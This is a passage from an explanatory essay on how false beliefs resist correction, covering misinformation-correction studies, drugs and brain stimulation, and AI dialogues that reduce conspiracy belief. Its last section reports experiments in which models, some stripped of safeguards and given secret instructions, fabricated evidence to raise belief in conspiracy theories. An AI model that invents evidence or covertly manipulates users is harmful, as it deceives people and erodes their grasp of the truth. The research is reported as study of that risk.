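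Readers relied on the false information just as much when the correction came immediately as when it came later, although an immediate correction left them less time to draw conclusions from it. They were drawing new conclusions from a claim they knew to be false, rather than keeping conclusions from before the correction, as Ruth kept her low opinion of her cousin. Giving them another explanation, such as evidence of arson, did help. Without one, they had no cause for the fire and explosions, and they seem to have filled the gap with the only cause anyone had mentioned.

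Most of the readers had changed their minds about the closet and would have said it was empty if asked directly. But many of them still reasoned as if the closet weren't empty when they explained why the warehouse exploded.

### What attention contributes

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James wrote that the will's essential achievement is "to attend to a difficult object and hold it fast before the mind". He describes a drinker who always has a reason for the next glass, such as that it is a new brand he ought to try, or that it has already been poured and would be a shame to waste. James thinks the man won't remain a drunkard for long if he can keep in mind that this is what being a drunkard is. The man knows all along that this description is true, and his effort goes into keeping his excuses from displacing it. James didn't think anyone could keep up such an effort for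 more than a few seconds at a time. What people call sustained attention is repeatedly bringing the subject back to mind when it slips away.

James also partly shared Spinoza's view. In his chapter on belief, he discusses Spinoza's example of someone who imagines a winged horse and thinks of nothing else. That person would believe the horse was real, because "any object which remains uncontradicted is ipso facto believed". To disbelieve in the horse, she would have to think of something that conflicts with it.

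On this account, attention in the later experiments serves to keep the conflicting thought in mind together with the claim. Gilbert's readers could tell that a statement was false only from the colour of the text, and the digits drew their attention away from it. Richter's students needed no effort to keep in mind that soap is inedible, because they thought of it as soon as they read the sentence. The warehouse readers could recall the correction when asked about it, but a question about explosions reminded them of the gas cylinders instead.

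In "Mental Ballistics" (2003), Galen Strawson argues that most thinking isn't something we do, and that we have much less control over it than we suppose. We can set our minds to a problem, and drag them back when they wander, but then we have to wait and see what comes. He calls the active part "prefatory" and "catalytic". If Ruth asks herself whether the café can really have closed, she doesn't choose to remember the coffee she bought ten minutes ago. If the memory comes, she disbelieves the stranger without deciding to, as Hieronymi's account of evaluative control would lead us to expect.

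One might object that people control some kinds of reasoning very closely. Someone doing long division decides what to work out next, writes it down and checks it by multiplying back. Strawson can reply that each digit still just occurs to her once she asks herself for it. That seems right about the digits, but she has also arranged the work so that she will probably notice a wrong digit at the next line. Someone who can choose which questions to ask, and in what order, has a good deal of influence over which mistakes she catches, even if every answer just occurs to her.

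James would have accepted much of this, since he also thought the effort could only keep an idea in mind. He and Strawson differ mainly over how much that amounts to. For rejecting a false claim, it may amount to a lot, because a conflicting thought won't do much good if it slips away immediately.

People don't seem to need attention to reject a claim that conflicts with something they firmly believe. They may need it when the claim is unfamiliar and only a label marks it as false, although the Brussels students judged no better when they had nothing else to do. Their results are also evidence that attention isn't enough. They knew which speaker to disregard and had good reason to be careful, but the false statements still affected how harshly they judged.

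Attention can strengthen a false belief if it is directed at the wrong thing. James advised people who wanted to believe something to keep acting as if it were real, and he was confident that it would eventually seem real to them. A person with a paranoid delusion may think about her persecutors all day and find more evidence of them everywhere. More of the same thinking won't help her, and she would have to turn her attention to a question whose answer could count against the delusion.

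In all of these experiments, the researchers also either told participants which statements were false or gave them statements they could recognise as false. People with false beliefs rarely get that help. Nobody has told Ruth that her belief about the 11.40 train is false, and it fits everything else she thinks about her evening, so even concentrating hard on it is unlikely to bring to mind anything that contradicts it. Checking the timetable would help her more.

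## Drugs and brain stimulation that affect belief

Researchers have used drugs and brain stimulation to change how far people shift their opinions when they get new information, and how much a belief frightens or preoccupies them. Both effects matter for false beliefs, because people who barely respond to evidence, or are too frightened to test their beliefs, will keep their mistakes. But nothing researchers have tried on real people removes one chosen belief and leaves everything else alone, as the antidote in the Waterloo example did.

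### Estimating the same risk twice

Many experiments on how people update their beliefs use a task that the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant reads the name of an unpleasant event, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, and estimates the chance that it will happen to her. She then sees how often it happens to people in similar circumstances. Later she estimates the chance of each event again. Her score for each event is how many percentage points her estimate moved towards the figure she saw.

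People usually change their estimate of a risk more after good news than after bad news. *Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain* (Sharot, Kanai and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with the following numbers. Suppose a woman puts her chance of cancer at 40 per cent, learns that the average is 30, and later says 31. The news was good, and she moved 9 points. Had she started at 10 per cent, the same average would have been bad news, and a later answer of 14 would have been a move of only 4 points. If she answered like this throughout, her average change would be 5 points larger after good news than after bad news.

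They tried to remove this difference with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field that disturbs brain activity beneath it. They randomly assigned 30 volunteers to three groups of ten. Each group received 40 seconds of stimulation at a different site: the left inferior frontal gyrus (a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe), the matching fold on the right, or a control site at the back of the head. Everyone began the task five minutes later.

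All ten people in the right-side group and nine in the control group changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, but only four in the left-side group did. The left-side group responded to good news about as much as the control group but responded more to bad news. They remembered the figures no better than the others, so the stimulation seems to have changed how they used bad news rather than whether they took it in. Sharot and her colleagues suggest that the left gyrus normally keeps bad news from affecting beliefs.

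Ten people per group is very few, so the result needs repeating with more. If it holds up, the figures, not the magnetic stimulation, gave people a reason to think that cancer was more likely. The stimulation changed how far people followed the figures.

The drug L-DOPA had the opposite effect. It treats Parkinson's disease by raising the level of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) had 21 volunteers do the task twice, a week apart, once after L-DOPA and once after a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. On L-DOPA, about three-quarters of the volunteers revised their estimates less after bad news than they had on the placebo, while their response to good news hardly changed. Another 19 people took citalopram, an antidepressant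 that acts on serotonin, and it made no detectable difference.

L-DOPA doesn't seem to make people more hopeful about everything. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, volunteers saw how a market had moved and said whether they thought their own stocks had gone up or down. Those on L-DOPA gave much the same answers as those on a placebo, whether the market had risen or fallen.

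Neither the magnet nor the drug responds to whether a person's first estimate was wrong. The figures in the task are averages, so a lifelong non-smoker who puts her risk of lung cancer below the average is probably right. Stimulation that moved her estimate closer to the average would make it less accurate. Sharot and her colleagues warn against concluding that disrupting the left gyrus improves learning or decisions in general.

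### Ketamine and pessimism

People with depression often don't show the usual preference for good news. Bottemanne, Morlaas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases*, gave the task to 26 patients in Paris whose depression had not improved on at least two antidepressants. Over a week, the patients then received three infusions of ketamine, an anaesthetic that can relieve depression within hours.

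The researchers estimated patients' learning rates. A learning rate is roughly the share of the gap between an estimate and the true figure that a person closes. Before treatment, the rates were about the same for good news (0.53) and bad news (0.49). Four hours after the first infusion, they were 0.51 and 0.36. If the true figure was 20 points worse than a patient had thought, she would have moved her estimate about 10 points before ketamine and about 7 after it. The difference remained at the end of the week, when the patients' depression scores had also fallen. Those who favoured good news most tended to have the fewest symptoms.

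On this evidence, the patients became less responsive to bad news, even though it was correct, and no more open to good news. That may be an acceptable trade-off for relief from severe depression, but it is an odd way to correct a false belief. The task also didn't cover the beliefs that trouble depressed people most, such as the belief that they are worthless. *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression* similarly distinguishes treatments that dispute the content of negative thoughts, as cognitive behavioural therapy often does, from treatments that aim to change how patients revise their beliefs.

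The study can't show that ketamine caused the change. Everyone knew who was getting the drug, there was no placebo group, and the 30 healthy people in the comparison group took no ketamine. The patients also stayed on their other antidepressants. In a statistical analysis, the change in updating accounted for about a fifth of the fall in depression scores, but patients who already felt better for some other reason might also have given less weight to bad news.

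### Whether the task creates the bias

Some psychologists think the results of these experiments may be an artefact of arithmetic. In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), Punit Shah and colleagues argue that rational people could appear to favour good news in this task. They told the blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* (2016), that equal changes in percentage points aren't equal proportional changes in risk. Lowering an estimate from 45 per cent to 30 cuts it by a third, while raising one from 15 to 30 doubles it.

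This could affect the score of someone like Ruth, who lives on the top floor and so thinks her odds of being burgled are half the average person's. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If she believes the average chance is 50 per cent, the average odds are 1 and hers are 0.5, which makes her own chance 33.3 per cent. When she learns that the average is really 30 per cent, she halves those odds too and lowers her estimate to 17.6 per cent, a drop of 15.7 percentage points.

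Now suppose she had believed that the average was 10 per cent. She would have put her own chance at 5.3 per cent, and the news that the average is 30 would again have taken her to 17.6. This time she moves only about 12 points. She was wrong about the average by 20 points in both cases and reasoned perfectly in both, yet she looks like an optimist. The result depends on how she compares herself with other people:

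| Ruth's odds compared with the average | Move after good news | Move after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 16 points | 12 points |
| The same | 20 points | 20 points |
| Double | 21 points | 28 points |

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that real participants are mostly like Ruth in the middle row. The average ratio in one of their data sets was 1.12, which they could not distinguish from 1. The simulated people in Shah's paper averaged 0.70. When Garrett and Sharot compared each participant with a perfect reasoner, participants' updates still fell further short of the reasoner's after bad news than after good news.

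Garrett and Sharot also showed one way the task can mislead. They simulated participants who chose their first estimates at random and then moved a random part of the way towards the true figure. When most of the true figures were low, these participants seemed to favour good news about bad events in all 1,000 simulated experiments, because an estimate can be further above a low figure than below it, which leaves more room to move down. The effect vanished when the figures were spread evenly around the middle of the scale. In the stimulation and L-DOPA experiments, the figures were between 10 and 70 per cent and participants were told that the range was 3 to 77, which should have left similar room to move in both directions.

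If the arithmetic is responsible, people should look pessimistic about pleasant events, because a lower figure is then bad news. Shah's group found that they did. Garrett and Sharot object that the pleasant events included some that were almost certain to happen over a lifetime, such as receiving a present, and that Shah's group had made up the statistics for them. In Garrett and Sharot's own experiment, on events in the coming month, people favoured good news about both pleasant and unpleasant events. *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017) also reports optimistic updating in 51 people, with half of Shah's events removed. But *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* reports a further study where the bias appeared only for negative events.

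Events that are neither good nor bad should produce no optimism, but Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found an apparent bias for such events in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about events like buying laundry detergent in the next fortnight and found no bias, though their study was not preregistered. They also reanalysed Burton's data and found that most methods of analysis showed no clear bias in the experiments after the first. Burton's group had already complained that the answer varied with the sample and the method, so both groups agree that the result depends heavily on the choice of analysis.

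The bias can be hard to find even outside this argument. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel gave people climate forecasts and found a small preference for good news in one sample and none in a second, smaller one.

Shah's group concludes that the brain studies based on the task are uninterpretable, which seems too strong for the stimulation experiment. The same arithmetic applied to all three groups, so it can't by itself explain why one of them answered differently. The groups' first estimates were also similar. Stimulation could still have changed how people compared themselves with the average, but nobody can check because the experimenters didn't ask participants what they thought the average was. The criticism is a stronger objection to the label "optimism", because we can't say whether the stimulated group lost a bias or acquired one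 without knowing how a rational person would have changed their estimates.

### Stimulation and religious belief

The updating task measures casual estimates that few people would mind changing, but other experiments have targeted beliefs that people care about. Colin Holbrook and colleagues reminded volunteers of their own death and used magnetic stimulation to reduce activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, an area near the top of the brain that seems to signal when something is wrong. These volunteers reported less religious belief than people who received sham stimulation.

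All participants in that experiment received a reminder of death. *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief* repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, added a group that read about a neutral topic, and stimulated a different brain area for comparison. Stimulation again lowered professed belief in people reminded of death, but not in those who read about the neutral topic.

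The stimulation seems to have weakened a reaction to the thought of dying that normally makes people profess more belief. If it had weakened belief in God directly, it should have done so whatever people had been reading. Another team tried to reduce supernatural belief by strengthening people's ability to inhibit their first thoughts. In *Supernatural Belief Is Not Modulated by Intuitive Thinking Style or Cognitive Inhibition*, they passed a weak current over the right inferior frontal gyrus, but belief did not change.

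### Taking the fear out of a memory

Propranolol comes closer to acting on a single memory. It is an old drug for high blood pressure that blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. Some researchers think that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process they call reconsolidation. A drug that interferes at that moment might weaken the recalled memory without affecting others.

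In *Beyond extinction* (2009), Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet studied fear memories in 60 people over three days. On the first day, participants saw two pictures of spiders and received electric shocks with one of them. On the second day, one group took propranolol and then saw the shocked picture again, which was meant to reactivate the memory. A second group took a placebo before seeing it, and a third took the drug without seeing it. On the third day, the experimenters played sudden loud noises and measured how hard people blinked, because a frightened person normally blinks harder.

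People who had taken a placebo, or the drug without the reminder, still blinked harder, a sign of being startled, when they saw the picture that had been paired with shocks. People who had both the drug and the reminder did not, but they said they expected a shock about as strongly as everyone else did. They still knew which picture had come with shocks and thought it might again.

The drug therefore removed a fear and left the belief in place. The belief was also reasonable, since the picture really had come with shocks. Someone with a spider phobia may already know that house spiders are harmless, so losing the fear might be all she needs. But it wouldn't help Ruth, whose belief about the train doesn't frighten her.

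The result has been hard to repeat. Marieke Bos, Tom Beckers and Kindt herself reported in 2014 that propranolol had failed to reduce conditioned fear, and Natalie Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt reported another failure in 2017. In *Acute but not permanent effects of propranolol on fear memory expression in humans* (2019), Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues reported only a temporary effect. A drug that calms the body while it is active would be expected to have such an effect whether or not it changes the memory. Defenders of reconsolidation reply that a reminder unsettles a memory only under certain conditions, such as when the reminder contains some surprise. That may be true, but researchers can't yet reliably predict when those conditions hold, so it is difficult to count any failure against the theory.

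In 2015, Soeter and Kindt tested propranolol on 45 people who already feared spiders, in three groups of 15. Those who took the drug after two minutes near a tarantula became far more willing to approach one, and the change lasted at least a year. A placebo had no such effect, and neither did the drug without the tarantula. The treated people at first said they were just as afraid of spiders as before, and reported less fear only months later.

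One explanation is that the participants learned from their own behavior. Once they could go near spiders, they saw that nothing terrible happened and that they had stayed calm, and they eventually revised their opinion of themselves. If so, the drug made the evidence available, but they still had to draw the conclusion. This finding also needs confirming, because each group had 15 people.

Doctors have treated both post-traumatic stress and distress over a partner's infidelity by giving patients propranolol about an hour before they deliberately recall what happened. Dominic Wilkinson, in *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated*, calls the evidence for this treatment "somewhat mixed". He describes a woman who had been in agony for more than a year after discovering her husband's infidelity. After three sessions, her pain had faded and she could get on with her life. The treatment doesn't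 erase the memory, so she would still know that he had been unfaithful. But Wilkinson worries that emotion and memory are too closely connected for a drug to change one without affecting the other. If he is right, some patients may come to believe that what happened to them was less serious than it was.

### Delusions that stop mattering

Antipsychotic drugs have the best claim to change false beliefs. After taking them for a while, many people with delusions stop acting on their delusions, and some give them up. In *Psychosis as a state of aberrant salience* (2003), the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur argued that dopamine normally helps to mark things as important, so that a hungry person notices the smell of bread. He proposed that in psychosis the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, which makes ordinary things seem significant. A man might notice that a neighbour's curtains are half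 drawn and feel that this must have something to do with him. After weeks of such experiences he arrives at an explanation, perhaps that the neighbours are watching him for the police.

On this account, the delusion is the patient's attempt to explain what he feels, as the Capgras delusion may also be. Antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, which in Kapur's view reduces the feeling of significance. The man gets no new evidence, but the curtains stop seeming important, so what he has already noticed troubles him less.

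But the patient still has the belief. Kapur thought that the drug creates the conditions in which patients can work through a delusion, much as other people gradually give up an opinion that once mattered to them, and that some patients never finish. The patient may decide that he was ill, or that the police have lost interest in him. The drug can't determine which he decides, and in the second case he still falsely believes that the police were once interested in him.

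This also explains why delusions often come back when patients stop taking the drugs, and why the old delusion tends to return rather than a new one. The idea was still there, and it began to feel significant again. The drug does not act only on false ideas. Kapur accepted that it might also dull ordinary interests and pleasures, which would help explain why many patients dislike taking it.

Some evidence fits the account. In a small study that Romina Mizrahi, Kapur and others published in 2006, patients starting treatment showed less preoccupation with their symptoms, and acted on them less, sooner than their conviction weakened. Drugs that raise dopamine, including L-DOPA, can also cause delusions in people who take them for Parkinson's disease. It is harder to establish that a feeling of significance precedes the delusion, because patients usually have both by the time doctors meet them.

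A person with a paranoid delusion sees no reason to take an antidote. Kapur's theory partly answers this problem. If the drug weakens the feeling that the patient keeps mistaking for evidence, he may become able to judge for himself that the delusion is false. Someone else may still have to decide at the start that he is ill.

### Psychedelics and loosened beliefs

Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston suggested in 2019 that psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, reduce the brain's confidence in its most general and deeply held assumptions, so that new information can change them. Their theory, called REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when the predictions fail. The more confident it is in a prediction, the less it corrects itself.

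Suppose a man is 95 per cent sure that nobody could like him, which puts the odds at 19 to 1. An evening with friends then gives him evidence that is four times as likely if he is wrong as if he is right. His odds fall to 4.75 to 1, so he is still about 83 per cent sure. If a drug had first lowered his confidence to 70 per cent, he would still have held the belief, but the same evening would then have taken him to about 37 per cent.

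*Belief traps* (Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of stubborn beliefs that makes loosening look even more useful. In the model, a belief grows stronger with the evidence a person perceives, but the belief also biases how she perceives it. If both effects are strong, the same facts can sustain either belief or disbelief. Evidence against the belief then has little effect until it accumulates to a tipping point, where the belief collapses. If the person thinks in less black-and-white terms, or is less prone to see what she expects, her opinion changes gradually with the evidence.

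A drug that had this effect would not have to target false beliefs specifically, because the evidence would correct them. This is probably the best hope for treating false beliefs with a drug. But the result would also depend on what evidence the person met next. If the man in the example had been 95 per cent sure of something true, such as that his bank would never ask for his password, and had spent the evening with a persuasive fraudster, his confidence would have fallen by the same amount. Scheffer and colleagues themselves recommend "organized rational override", as in cognitive behavioural therapy, where a therapist helps the patient to keep confronting the evidence.

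There is little direct evidence that psychedelics loosen beliefs. Jonathan Kanen and colleagues (2022) gave LSD or a placebo to 19 healthy volunteers and found that those on LSD adjusted their choices faster in response to rewards and punishments. Richard Zeifman and colleagues (2023) gave 11 healthy people a very small dose of psilocybin and, four weeks later, a large one. After the large dose, they became less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves, and the change was still present a month later. Both findings fit the theory, but the psilocybin study can't establish much because it was so small and participants could easily tell which dose they had taken.

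Surveys suggest that psychedelics also change beliefs about the nature of reality. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) questioned people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies and found that they moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that mind is present throughout nature. Sandeep Nayak and Roland Griffiths (2022) surveyed 1,606 people who said a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs. The proportion who thought plants were conscious rose from 26 per cent before the experience to 61 per cent after. That survey recruited only people whose beliefs had changed and relied on their memory of their earlier beliefs. When Nayak and other colleagues later followed people from before their experience, they again found that participants attributed more mind to other things, but few switched between belief and atheism.

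In 2025 Griffiths's group published a small trial in which clergy from several religions took psilocybin. Six months later they reported more positive changes in their religious attitudes and practices than clergy on a waiting list. The participants had volunteered and knew what they were getting, so the trial is weak evidence about clergy in general. Still, their religious beliefs were very deeply held, and the drug seems to have strengthened their commitment, which a simple version of the loosening theory would not predict.

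People on psychedelics also often feel that they have suddenly understood something, and this feeling can mislead them. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect without drugs. They gave people claims with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", and asked them to unscramble the word and judge whether the claim was true. People rated claims as truer when the solution had come to them suddenly. Unscrambling a word provides no evidence for the claim, so they had apparently transferred the feeling of insight from the puzzle to the claim.

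Hugh McGovern, Laukkonen and others argued in 2024 that psychedelics could produce false insights in a similar way. They proposed that the drugs relax the assumptions that would normally rule out a strange idea, and a strong feeling of discovery then makes the idea convincing. Consistent with this, Natasha Mason and colleagues (2021) had given 60 volunteers either psilocybin or a placebo and found that, while the drug was active, those who took it rated their ideas as more insightful but did worse on tests of creative thinking.

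Some insights people have on psychedelics are surely true, and a person who suddenly becomes convinced that she drinks too much may be right. She can't know this from the feeling of insight, because a false idea could have felt the same, but she can check by counting the bottles in her recycling. It is much harder to think of an observation that would show her she was wrong about the minds of plants.

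## Conversations with an AI that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs

Even if a drug loosens a belief, someone still has to supply the evidence against it. This is hard with conspiracy theories because a keen believer often knows more about the supposed plot than the person arguing with her, and different believers rely on different evidence. Language models learn from text about most of these theories, so a model can respond to the points a particular believer raises. The believer still has to weigh the model's arguments, and if she changes her mind, she does so by what Hieronymi calls evaluative control.

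### The 2024 experiments

Many psychologists thought that people believe conspiracy theories because doing so meets a need, such as feeling in control, and that evidence would do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never seen good evidence that addressed their own reasons. They tested this by having 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

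Suppose Ruth's cousin, who believes that NASA faked the Moon landings, takes part. He first describes the theory in his own words and gives his evidence, for instance that the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. The model summarizes this in one sentence, and he rates his confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). He and the model exchange three rounds of messages. The model has his reasons, his rating and instructions to persuade him that the theory is wrong, so it might tell him that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out. After about eight minutes he rates the same sentence again. People in the control group talk to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

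In the first experiment, belief fell by an average of 21 per cent among people who argued with the model and 1 per cent in the control group. In the second, the figures were 19 and 3 per cent. About a quarter of those who argued with the model in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. When the researchers contacted them again after ten days and after two months, their average belief had not detectably risen. Even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell about 6 points more than in the control group.

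The effects spread a little beyond the theory discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points, and people in the second experiment became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. These participants adjusted some related beliefs without help, whereas the antidote in the Waterloo example did not change Ruth's opinion of her cousin.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is a good record, but it comes from one model that had not been told to deceive.

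*Science*, which published the article, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that correcting these problems left the results much the same. In their corrected files, posted in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the main analyses include 2,044 people and the average fall in belief is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. Some exact figures may change, but the main effect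 looks secure.

Later experiments extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and to theories that arose in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*).

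### Removing one ingredient at a time

Participants might have changed their minds because of the facts, because they deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or because they warmed to a patient listener. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) divided 1,290 believers among eight versions of the experiment, most of which removed or changed one feature of the original.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
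|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participant warned that the model would try to persuade | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before the participant sets out the evidence | 10.3 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

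Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model still told people their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead of facts. It might ask someone who thought 9/11 was an inside job to consider the victims and the firefighters. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

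If the rated sentence mentioned the waving flag, Ruth's cousin could lower his rating because he had conceded the point about the flag, while still thinking that NASA faked the landings. The version that left out the participant's evidence and stated only the theory avoided this problem, and belief fell at least as far.

Rapport seems to have contributed little. When the researchers told the model to inform people, it did much less to build rapport or find common ground, yet belief fell just as much. Back-and-forth discussion wasn't essential either. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to each believer had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

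People also don't have to know that they are talking to a machine. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people, in which those who thought their partner was a human expert lowered their beliefs about as much as the others. In the earlier experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but that even those with fairly low trust lowered their beliefs by about 11 points.

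These comparisons can't rule out smaller contributions from the other ingredients. Most versions had about 130 people, so they could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including sources, logical arguments and rival explanations. Rival explanations may matter a lot, since readers of the warehouse story relied less on the gas cylinders once they had another cause for the fire.

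A model may also weaken a belief by asking questions. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theories, and their conviction was weaker afterwards. So believers may be able to find some of the counterevidence themselves if someone shows them where to look.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

If these conversations persuade mainly through facts, a model that invents facts might be just as persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model with secret instructions to argue for or against it.

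The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training. Belief started at about 55 points. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between these shifts could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the model supplied made-up evidence.

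Participants also liked the misleading model better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, found it more informative and less adversarial, and trusted AI slightly more afterward than those who had talked to the debunking model. This isn't very surprising, since the model agreed with a theory they already found partly credible and told them things few other people would have.

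Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. The false beliefs it encouraged were also easy to correct: a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the first one's false claims, lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But participants also learned that the first model had misled them, which would make almost anyone suspicious of what it had told them.

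In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories, but when it argued for them it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of those conversations it failed to argue for the theory. Often it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations.

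When the model did argue for the theory, though, its effect was still nearly two-thirds as large as in the second experiment. It could do this by choosing true facts that misleadingly supported the theory, so checking each claim separately would turn up few errors. For example, aircraft do seed clouds, and the US Army did spray particles over American cities in secret tests during the Cold War. Someone who hears both facts without any counterevidence may reasonably take chemtrails more seriously, although neither fact shows that the trails behind passenger jets contain anything unusual.

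The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to increase belief in the conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by between 16 and 23 points. Making more false claims didn't clearly make a model more persuasive. An automated fact-check classed 41 per cent of Claude's claims for the conspiracies as false, compared with 89 per cent of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

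The researchers also asked participants in this experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance, after conversations with the three models that followed instructions to promote the theory.

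A belief is supposed to guide action, so perhaps the new false beliefs were shallower than the ratings suggest. But people have other reasons for keeping quiet about a conspiracy theory, such as fear of looking foolish. Debunking reduced sharing even among people whose belief had not fallen, so the posts are not a reliable measure of belief either. Costello and colleagues also had to rely on what people said they would share, because having them actually spread the theories would have been unethical.

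### How persuasive models treat the facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed opinions on British political issues, where two sides may agree on many facts and still disagree about what to do. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The AI still moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did.

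The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This may be consistent with the conspiracy experiments, where shorter replies worked at least as well, because even the "short" conversations there contained nearly 600 words from the model, or about 200 words a reply, far more than the debaters wrote.

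When a model persuades people by making many claims, not all of those claims have to be true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and another group of colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. They scored each checkable claim from 0 to 100 and measured accuracy as the share of claims that scored above 50.

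This doesn't mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths. A model prompted to make more claims may run out of accurate ones and start using false ones, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that a larger share of falsehoods doesn't make a case more persuasive. But if developers train a model only on how far it shifts people's opinions, the training rewards a false claim as much as a true one that shifts them equally far. Developers who want the model to be accurate as well as persuasive would have to reward accuracy separately.

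### Whether the argument favours true beliefs

Conspiracy believers may be more reasonable than psychologists had assumed. In these experiments, they changed their minds when a model answered their actual reasons, but hardly did so when it offered stories and sympathy. In the 2024 experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs based on evidence also changed their minds more, although they filled it in about 12 days after the conversation.

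A less comforting reading is that the method works for any claim, true or false. The best evidence for this, at least for people who start out undecided, is that arguing for and against the same kind of theory had nearly equal effects. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories didn't include people firmly convinced that a theory was false, who may be harder to persuade.

The two readings are compatible. If Ruth's cousin gives up the Moon theory because he learns about the rod in the flag, he is responding to a reason. He would also have been responding to an apparent reason if the model had made up a NASA engineer who confessed to the hoax. He can't check either claim during an eight-minute conversation, and it is normally sensible to accept apparent evidence from a source that is usually right.

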